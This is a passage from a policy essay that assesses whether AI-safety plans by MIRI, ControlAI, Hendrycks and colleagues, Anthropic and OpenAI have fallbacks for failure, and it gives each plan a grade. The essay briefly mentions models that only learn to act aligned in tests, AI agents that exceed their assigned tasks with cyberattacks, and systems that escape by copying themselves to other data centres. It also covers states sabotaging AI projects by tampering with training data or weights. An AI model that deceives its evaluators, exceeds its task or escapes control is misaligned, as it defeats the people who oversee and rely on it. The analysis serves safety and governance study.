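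But governments have to care about the second matter too. Suppose ten countries had to carry out the plan, and each had a 95% chance of doing so properly for 20 years. If their chances were independent, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. In reality, one country's defection makes the next more likely, so they would tend to fail together. A plan that needs this much to go right should have something to offer in the other 40% of cases.

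The phrase also makes it difficult to learn from failure. If somebody built a superintelligence in year eight, a defender of the plan could always reply that some country had executed it badly. That might be true, but the limits might also have been wrong even though every country followed them. Better enforcement would address poor execution, but it would achieve very little if the limits were wrong.

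### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's second plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, might seem to be a fallback in case the first fails. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everybody relevant in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and try to convince them to take a stance. Countries would pass national laws first and build pressure for a treaty.

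ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* describes a campaign to get *A Narrow Path* adopted. The campaign applies that plan's principles, and success would mean national bans enforced by an international agreement. Its policies are also similar to the plan's, and include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, and a licensing system.

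The campaign began with a pilot among British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from different parties publicly supported it, over a third of those ControlAI says it had briefed. That rate is impressive for a small organisation with an alarming message, and it suggests that many politicians ignore the risk of extinction mainly because nobody has explained it to them. But it also implies that ControlAI had briefed only about 60 people, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Publicly supporting a campaign is also much easier than voting for a law that would shut down a profitable industry. ControlAI then turned to the British executive, with a draft AI bill, and to the United States.

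ControlAI argues that each country that acts makes a global restriction more likely, which is plausible. But a British law would do little to slow a company that trains its models in California or Beijing, and MIRI estimates that even a pause across the whole United States would gain only months.

ControlAI says organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR, hope that a company or government will take "some unspecified action" once a test finds something. It calls such plans non-strategic because they leave the hardest part to someone else. This criticism is fair, and it resembles the test for a fallback, which also requires an action and somebody to take it. The Direct Institutional Plan does better because it specifies which laws lawmakers should pass. But ControlAI considers a plan strategic if carrying it out successfully would solve the whole problem, and a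 plan can meet that standard without providing for lawmakers who refuse.

In that case, ControlAI offers more campaigning. It chose an approach that improves with every additional person, and it says there is always room for more branches of government and more countries. This is reasonable for a campaign group, which can't close a data centre and might hurt its cause by publishing a fallback. A minister who knew that ControlAI would settle for less would have an easy reason to refuse the ban. ControlAI also attributes much of the inaction so far to the widespread belief that superintelligence is inevitable, and a plan for losing could strengthen that belief.

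The argument is weaker when applied to the governments that ControlAI advises. A minister who has already rejected the ban gains nothing from not hearing about second-best measures, and the plan contains several that would be useful without one. A government could license large training runs, demand safety cases and require companies to be able to shut their models down. If ControlAI told ministers which of these to adopt first when a ban isn't achievable, it would have the start of a fallback plan.

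## Superintelligence Strategy: sabotage as threat and as last resort

Unlike the MIRI and ControlAI plans, which need governments to agree, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) starts from the fact that governments distrust each other. It relies on MAIM, the threat that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

Superintelligence Strategy relies mainly on the threat of sabotage, which works best if nobody ever has to sabotage anything. If a state ignores the threat, the fallback is for its rivals to carry it out.

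### Why a great power wouldn't let a rival win

Suppose an American company hands all of its AI research over to AI systems, and the Chinese government finds out. If the Americans keep control of what they build, they might soon have weapons nobody can match, perhaps including a way to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the resulting system threatens China and everyone else. China is in danger either way, so it has a strong reason to stop the project without waiting to see which happens.

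An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make this point about Russia, which would hardly stake its survival on such a promise. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.)

How frightened a rival should be depends on how large a lead could become. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but that gap might become impossible to close if one of them achieved what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, with a huge number of AI researchers working at machine speed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that China would probably remain a great power even if the United States reached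 superintelligence first, as long as Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI.

States also have the means to carry out the threat. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would fall behind while doing so.

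A government considering a bid for superintelligence therefore has to assume that its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. The government would spend a fortune, alarm every other nuclear power and probably fail to get superintelligence. It does better by holding back, as long as the same threat makes its rivals hold back too. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. MAIM's great advantage over MIRI's plan is that a threat can work between governments that refuse to negotiate.

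### The escalation ladder

The attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe get steadily more violent, and they call this sequence an escalation ladder.

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
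3. Overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

An escalation ladder gives both sides chances to stop before a war. If a government discovers that its rival has hacked a data center's cooling system, it learns that the rival's threats are serious, and it can still back down before anyone has died.

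Covert sabotage is less useful as a warning. Training runs often give disappointing results without any sabotage, so the victim might never realise that somebody interfered. That lowers the risk of retaliation, but a state can't be deterred by an attack it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state doesn't need to know who attacked it, since the general risk of sabotage can deter it, and that seems right.

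Several measures would keep the arrangement stable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres away from cities. States would also build up their cyberweapons, so that they had an option before missiles, and tell each other which projects they would attack. They would avoid hardening AI projects too much against sabotage. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a superpower with a perfect shield could have attacked without fear of retaliation. A state with an invulnerable data centre could likewise race without fear of sabotage, so its rivals might strike before the data centre was finished.

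All these measures are safeguards.

### The three strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues consider three other strategies before proposing their own. The hands-off strategy would leave AI companies free to build what they like, sell chips to anybody and release the weights of powerful models. Its supporters think AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that terrorists could use the released models to make biological weapons and that rival states would get the chips.

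The second is a voluntary moratorium, in which states stop once AI systems show dangerous abilities such as hacking. But militaries want AI that can hack, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and a promise to stop would mean little without verification or enforcement. This is a good objection to a pause that relies on goodwill, but a weaker one to MIRI's draft agreement, which has inspectors and lets members bomb a forbidden data centre.

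The last strategy is monopoly. A US congressional commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, in which the American government would try to build superintelligence before any other country. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that satellites would spot such a project, missiles could reach it, and China would have no reason to wait for it to finish. An attempt to make America safe might therefore start a conflict with China.

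*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't return to any of these strategies as a fallback. But if deterrence broke down, governments would face very similar choices. They could race for a monopoly, make a desperate attempt at a moratorium, or let the companies carry on. A ranking of the three would have been useful.

### When rivals believe the threat

If the threat works, no state begins a recursion. Companies can keep selling ordinary AI products, and nobody attacks anybody.

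Deterrence probably can't last forever. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it would slow AI down rather than halt it permanently, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves only hope to hold off superintelligence "for some years". They want states to use that time to build a system of deterrence that rests on verification as well as spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* ends by suggesting that the great powers, once their relations had improved, could attempt a slow recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits.

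Superintelligence Strategy has a sensible way for states to stop threatening each other if all goes well. It doesn't cover what they should do if time runs out and they still distrust each other, beyond continuing to threaten sabotage.

### When a rival carries on anyway

If China begins an intelligence recursion because it thinks the United States is bluffing, the United States can start with covert sabotage and escalate until the project stops. This passes the test for a fallback because it specifies a failure (a state ignores the threat), a different action (sabotage), and who carries it out (rival states).

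Sabotage under MAIM counts as a fallback, even though enforcement counts as a safeguard in MIRI's plan. The difference is that MIRI's coalition would still exist after disabling a forbidden project. The simplest form of MAIM has no coalition and relies only on the threat of sabotage, so deterrence has failed for any state that races anyway. The distinction is less clear on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. A small cyberattack meant to convince China to take the threat seriously is still an attempt to rescue deterrence, whereas an attack meant to cripple the project is the fallback.

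An official would reasonably read the ladder as advice. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build the cyberweapons, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, says that policymakers "must put this strategy into action." Hendrycks and colleagues do say they are describing a strategic dynamic and not advocating attacks, which makes the provision sound more like a forecast. It still gets a grade of "full", and it is a more definite answer to failure than anything in MIRI's or ControlAI's plans.

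Even successful sabotage would mostly delay China, which would keep its researchers and knowledge and could rebuild with better security. China could also sabotage American projects in return. That may be acceptable to somebody who wants everyone to slow down, but it is a serious drawback for a government that cares about its own AI industry. The best use of the delay would be to get inspectors into China's data centres before it tried again, and the threat of another attack might help persuade China to admit them.

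### When sabotage fails or comes too late

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that wants superintelligence at any cost. Other states would escalate step by step and threaten the most severe sabotage against the riskiest methods, above all a recursion. The rival might then choose a safer method. Even if it didn't, it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions were hostile and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps."

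*Superintelligence Strategy* puts missile strikes and then a wider war at the top of its escalation ladder. It describes these as steps leaders may contemplate, but doesn't say when a leader should choose them, or when the risk of nuclear war would become worse than the risk of letting the project finish. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, and leaders could face the decision to launch them sooner than anybody wanted.

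This provision is partial because it specifies a failure and the states that must respond to it, but no definite action. MIRI's sentence about the covert project that enforcement can't stop is partial in much the same way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives no guidance on what a government should do if its rival finishes building a superintelligence. By then the system might have copied itself to other data centres, or given its owners defences that make an attack hopeless. The losing government could offer to surrender some of its power in return for guarantees, rush to build its own superintelligence, or keep fighting while its nuclear weapons still worked. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, which would leave time to intervene, but some critics expect it to take only days or weeks.

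### When a state loses control of its own project

The threat of sabotage also reduces the risk of losing control of AI, because states that fear sabotage attempt fewer recursions. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control mainly as something to prevent. They oppose a recursion under competitive pressure, when people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. They would allow one only later, if it were done slowly and with other countries watching.

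But an American company might ignore all this and lose control of its system. The US government could shut down a data centre in Texas without a cyberweapon, by cutting off its electricity. If the system had already spread to computers abroad, however, the United States would need help, and the countries best able to help might be the rivals that had spent years preparing to attack American AI.

If the president warns other states, they might help, or they might respond with missiles. Saying nothing would waste the days in which a joint response could still work. MIRI's proposed hotline between Washington and Beijing would be useful here, as would a prior agreement on what a state may do when another asks for help. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains no such procedure, so its grade for this failure is "none". The omission is surprising because the paper gives loss of control as one of two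 reasons why states would sabotage each other.

### Do the other two pillars help?

Deterrence is one of the plan's three pillars. The others are nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which keeps a country strong while AI transforms its economy and its army. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the strategy for the general public, presents nonproliferation and competitiveness as supplements to MAIM. They might still offer some protection if deterrence failed.

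Under nonproliferation, governments would track AI chips roughly as they track the material for nuclear bombs. Companies would protect model weights from theft and stop customers from using AI to make weapons. These measures would help a good deal if a rival tried to rebuild after successful sabotage, because export controls would make new chips harder to get. Chip records might also help investigators find the computers an escaped AI system was using. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed the records to catch smugglers, so someone would have to adapt them for that search before an escape.

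Nonproliferation would do almost nothing against a great power that already had superintelligence. It is meant to keep chips and models away from terrorists, and that government would have its own.

Competitiveness includes making drones and AI chips at home and using AI in the armed forces without handing over important decisions. A country that had done this would be better prepared if failed sabotage led to a conventional war, and would have less reason to panic over a rival's small lead. But the case for MAIM rests on the claim that a state with superintelligence could overwhelm all others. If that is true, having more ordinary drones won't protect the other states. The two pillars are worth having for other reasons, but they mainly protect against milder failures.

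### Losing Taiwan

The clearest contingency measure in *Superintelligence Strategy* is for the United States to build its own chip factories. American AI companies have depended on factories in Taiwan for their best chips, and a Chinese invasion or blockade of the island could cut off that supply. TIME gives Chinese competition as another reason to build the factories, since it could erode the West's present advantage in chips.

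This has all three parts of a fallback: the loss of Taiwan's factories, a switch to American ones, and a government and an industry responsible for the switch. Its weakness is that the American factories must already exist when Taiwan is invaded, and they take years to build.

American chip factories guard against a supply chain failure, but the plan relies mainly on deterrence, which could survive the loss of Taiwan or fail while the factories there were still running. The two failures might also happen together. If China feared that an American company was about to begin a recursion, it could cut off Taiwan's chips to slow the company down. American factories would then protect the United States from the kind of sabotage that is supposed to deter it. Their effect on MAIM would probably be modest, since American data centres would remain easy targets. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues advise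 states both to stay vulnerable for the sake of stability and to secure their chip supply, and each new factory in Arizona would make the first slightly harder to do.

### What has changed since

Superintelligence Strategy introduced MAIM by comparing it to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks has defended the strategy since publishing it, but his emphasis has shifted. In September 2025, he and Khoja called the comparison a teaching aid and stressed the differences. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM involves disabling a project before it becomes dangerous, so it requires neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who attacked.

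They also defended a more modest standard of success, arguing that deterrence could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, because it might slow a determined rival and push it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable aim, but it makes failure harder to identify, since a rival that is still racing, but more slowly and with more safeguards, might count as evidence that deterrence is working. A government would need to decide in advance how much progress it was willing to tolerate. The 2025 essay proposes a recursion as one red line but defends some ambiguity about the others. That ambiguity may help frighten a rival, but it gives the government making the threat less guidance on when to give up on it.

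## Anthropic: different roles for easy, hard and unsolvable alignment

Governments would have to carry out most of the plans from MIRI, ControlAI, and Hendrycks and colleagues. Anthropic trains frontier models itself, so it could act on much of its own plan immediately. *Core views on AI safety* describes three scenarios for how hard alignment might be and gives Anthropic a different role in each.

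Anthropic later backed the essay with a firm promise to stop training models it couldn't make safe. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends on what its competitors do.

### Three scenarios

In the optimistic scenario, the alignment techniques of 2023 are more or less sufficient. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answers people rate highly. The main dangers would then be misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic thinks its choices would matter much less in this case, and it might move some of its effort into helping policymakers.

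In the intermediate scenario, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for the dangers, develop safer training methods for powerful models and spread those methods to other developers. It expected its research to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than humans, and so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would collect as much evidence as it could that safety techniques don't work. It would then "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. There is also a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which everybody's efforts might go into safety research while AI progress halts. (Presumably alignment is solvable in this case, but only with far more time.)

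Anthropic calls this a portfolio because it wants its research to be useful whichever scenario turns out to be true. For example, better training methods would make AI safer if they worked. If years of research produced only methods that failed, that would be evidence that nobody can solve the problem, and the tests that exposed the failures could help persuade everyone else of that.

But Anthropic thinks it has to keep building frontier models to collect this evidence, because it expects only large models to provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous. Until it warns others of the danger, it behaves much the same in the pessimistic scenario as in the other two.

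### What is missing from the worst case

In its pessimistic scenario, where alignment is unsolvable, Anthropic would pursue a different aim, but it doesn't specify what evidence would make it switch. It treats the failure of its safety techniques as a key sign that alignment is unsolvable. But techniques often fail in research labs, and researchers respond by trying another one. Anthropic would need to decide in advance which failures, or how many, would convince it that no technique would work.

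Good test results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic expected to produce models that appear aligned even in very hard tests, which could mean that alignment was easy or that the models had only learned to act aligned. It thought most methods had almost no chance of distinguishing these cases. Its main hope was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network into steps that people can follow, which it called a "big, risky bet".

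Anthropic also doesn't name anyone who would decide that the pessimistic scenario had arrived, and it is vague about its own models. If nobody should develop very advanced AI, then Anthropic presumably shouldn't either, but it describes its role only as providing evidence and sounding the alarm. A company could do both while still training and selling models.

The alarm is therefore graded "partial". It is a different action and Anthropic would take it, but Anthropic doesn't state what event or evidence would trigger it. The halt in the near-pessimistic scenario is also partial, but weaker because it isn't assigned to anyone.

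The best part of the provision is its rule about the burden of proof. Anthropic wrote that it should always assume it may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it has enough evidence that it isn't. A company that applied this rule strictly would need good evidence of safety before each dangerous step, instead of continuing until it had good reason to think the step was dangerous.

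### How Anthropic was preparing for it

In the online discussion of the essay, readers asked about these gaps. One asked how likely each scenario was, and an Anthropic employee replied unofficially that the company's views averaged out to something close to equal weight on every possibility. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and thought nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it.

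Even so, Anthropic's research at the time in some ways focused more on the optimistic scenarios, because it seemed easier to make progress there, for example by raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. This is a sensible way to allocate researchers, but it meant that the scenario in which Anthropic would have to change course got less attention.

Anthropic's first goal for the pessimistic scenarios was to recognise whether it was in one. Besides using interpretability, it hoped to catch models attempting deception before they were good at it, perhaps in small models or early in training. Researchers might also give weak models deliberately poor supervision to see whether misalignment developed, so that they could study it in systems too limited to outwit them.

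These methods work best if dangerous behaviour develops gradually. When a reader asked about sudden jumps, Anthropic staff replied that abrupt changes in safety were very possible. They still expected a bit of continuity, because the abrupt changes they had seen in larger models tended to unfold over roughly tenfold increases in computing power. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer whose next model uses ten times as much computing power could go through the whole change in a single generation.

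One critic in the discussion pointed out that a slight increase in size had taken models from almost never getting three-digit sums right to getting 80% right. The critic wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 before it built anything larger. The critic also complained that Anthropic had explained little about how the alarm would work and had made no binding commitments. That was a fair complaint in March 2023, because an alarm is much more believable from a company that has already promised to stop.

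Somebody also has to listen to the warning. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, wrote that the team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change as they grow, pushed for better safety tests and answered officials' questions even when the answers didn't favour Anthropic. This candour should make officials more likely to believe bad news from the company, but they would still need a procedure for responding to it. One commenter suggested part of such a procedure, giving AI companies secure ways to share evidence of dangerous systems, but made clear that this was an invented example of what Anthropic might be doing.

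### The promise to pause

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The original commitment, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

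This promise supplied most of what the essay lacked. Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards, and it later said that this commitment held regardless of what other developers did. A pause of a few months to improve security would only be a safeguard, since Anthropic would then continue as before. But if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, adequate protections would never be ready, and the same rule would make the stop permanent. The promise therefore gets a grade of "full". Its weakness was that Anthropic could change its own rule.

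### The competitor clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay are in a competitor clause, which makes them depend on what rival developers do.

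| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
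| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The promised delays would therefore begin very late, around when AI dramatically speeds up AI research.

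The clause doesn't require a pause in the most worrying situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead there, so it doesn't have to wait for a strong safety argument. It also doesn't have to match its competitors' standards, because they don't all have good ones.

The clause is even less useful in the pessimistic scenario. If nobody can make such a system safe, no honest developer can argue that the risk is contained, and Anthropic would have to delay only if it was well ahead. Even then, the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses because its alignment research has failed. If the rival keeps working, the lead is gone within eight months, and Anthropic may resume even though the problem is no closer to being solved.

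If Anthropic is in a close race, thinks the risk across the industry is high, and continues partly because other developers would impose that risk anyway, it must compare its models and safety measures with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some redactions. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision to continue, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. In effect, it has kept a version of its 2023 commitment to sound the alarm but dropped the promise to stop that backed it.

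Unlike the essay, the policy specifies who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. They probably know the models as well as anybody, but Amodei would be judging whether to halt the company he runs.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026, it added that it might also pause in circumstances outside the competitor clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic was always free to do this, so the sentence mainly signals willingness, and outsiders couldn't use it to force a reluctant company to pause. The three promises in the competitor clause stayed the same.

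The definition of "highly capable" changed more. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, automated research was a plausible cause, and further acceleration looked likely. Automation that only offset a slowdown from other causes, keeping progress at its old speed, wouldn't meet this second condition. Anthropic could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without having to consider whether it leads.

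Other revisions were improvements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and it has to approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic argued this could leave the world less safe. It admitted the situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

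An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. GovAI, a research organisation whose initial reaction was rather negative, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company was not lowering any of its existing protections.

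The collective action argument is strong in the intermediate scenario, where another year of good alignment research might prevent a catastrophe, but much weaker in the pessimistic scenario. If no research can solve alignment, Anthropic gives up little of value by leaving the frontier, and leaving might be the most convincing evidence it could offer. People would probably listen to a company that gave up such a large business to warn the world, although Anthropic could reply that a company without frontier models soon loses its influence over governments. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion in late 2026.

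The critics mostly object that Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post on the new version, accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as exactly that commitment more than a dozen times, and had apparently told the critic to hold the company accountable for it.

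The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described mounting criticism that November from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

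Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document, and a company should be able to correct a bad rule. But Anthropic had foreseen the competition, warning in *Core views* that rapid progress might set off races that led companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. A promise to stop matters most during a race, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected a race. The critics are right that the old commitment no longer binds the company, even if some of Anthropic's reasons for dropping it are good.

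### Slowing down instead of stopping

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, favours keeping open the option of a coordinated pause. That option becomes a fallback once the companies or governments involved have agreed when to use it.

That September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, he was worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He thought that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He proposed three steps:

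1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its stated safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek to coordinate with authoritarian states, China in particular, while keeping their export controls on chips.

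Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei has since written that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators.

These steps are safeguards. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk, but in the pessimistic scenario researchers can't make enough progress in that time. The evaluators could still make a fallback more useful, because they would see failed safety techniques from the inside and have less reason to explain them away. They should know in advance which findings would require a company to stop. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic is planning a policy framework on the speed of AI development, which would be a good place to specify those findings.

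In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. The same month, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development in general was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is the most direct statement of a fallback that Anthropic or its leadership has made since dropping the pledge. It gives a clear action that Anthropic would take, with no exception for competitors. The grade is "partial" because the failure that would trigger the action is a change of mind, and Amodei doesn't say what evidence would cause it. The sentence also fits badly with the company's formal policy, which allows Anthropic to continue in a close race even when it thinks the risk is high.

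Anthropic's strategy is another reason to spell out the evidence. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company builds frontier models responsibly and competition for staff and customers then pushes other developers to do the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that this strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level, so Amodei has to believe that it can. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic will stop only when it gives up the belief its whole business rests on. Amodei might well give up that belief if the evidence were strong enough, but he shouldn't be the only judge of the evidence. Anthropic could put his sentence into the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change only with the board's approval, and specify what evidence would count and who outside the company would assess it.

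## OpenAI: what its governance statements say about failure

Between 2018 and 2026, OpenAI's leaders set out their views in a charter, several short statements and a safety policy, rather than in a single plan like Anthropic's essay. The promises in these documents are not always consistent. When OpenAI writes about what governments and other companies should do, it says very little about what happens if they don't. It is more definite about its own conduct, first in the Charter and later in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy, which requires it to halt work on certain dangerous models.

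### The promise to help a rival

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

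On paper, the clause is a full fallback. OpenAI's main plan was to build AGI itself, and if someone else is about to get there first, OpenAI is to help them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

OpenAI's promise to help a rival covers only a mild kind of failure, in which a careful rival is winning. It doesn't apply if the leading project is reckless, and OpenAI might well decide to race harder in that case. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. Few companies would be eager to find that a competitor deserved their help, and OpenAI could avoid giving it by forecasting that the rival had a 49% chance of success.

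It is also doubtful that the promise still stands, since the April 2026 principles omit it. In them, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't mention the Charter. He did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but predicting cooperation is much weaker than promising to stop competing.

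In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI developers must continue to compete and that it wanted many companies to succeed rather than one. This is hard to reconcile with its clause promising to abandon its own project and help somebody else's. OpenAI may never have formally withdrawn that clause, but it is not a reliable commitment.

### Why the 2023 statement leaves no second route

*Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, makes three proposals. First, the leading developers would coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Second, an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect and audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how they deploy their systems. Third,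 researchers would find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the statement calls an open question.

They then explained why they didn't propose stopping. They argued that the benefits of superintelligence are tremendous, the cost of building it falls each year, and the number of developers is growing rapidly. Preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work, so they concluded that "we have to get it right."

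This is a good argument for trying hard, but it doesn't make success any more likely. The effort can still fail, so there should be a plan for what to do if it does. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever considered only two courses, getting it right and stopping, and they ruled out stopping before they knew whether anyone could get it right.

OpenAI's reasons for ruling out a halt also count against its own proposals. If the number of developers is growing and costs are falling, inspectors have more projects to find every year. To enforce a limit on capability growth, they would have to detect anyone in the world who exceeded it, which is much the same job as detecting anyone who broke a halt. An authority that could enforce an agreed rate of growth could probably enforce a halt too.

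OpenAI's 2023 statement gets the grade "none" because it has no rule for when the authority should lower its limit on the yearly growth of AI capability. Suppose capability could be measured and the limit allowed it to double each year. After five years, the best systems could be 32 times as capable, even if safety research had made no progress. The authority would then need to lower the limit, perhaps to zero. OpenAI could fairly argue that a limit is easier to keep than a ban, because a company that can still make some progress has less reason to cheat, and this is a good reason to try a limit first.

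### The June 2026 plan: what if nobody can slow AI down?

By June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when safety research needed time to catch up. They thought such a body should "ultimately" exist because competition between companies and between countries is hard to escape.

In the meantime, OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that human researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas and find mistakes. They believe AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

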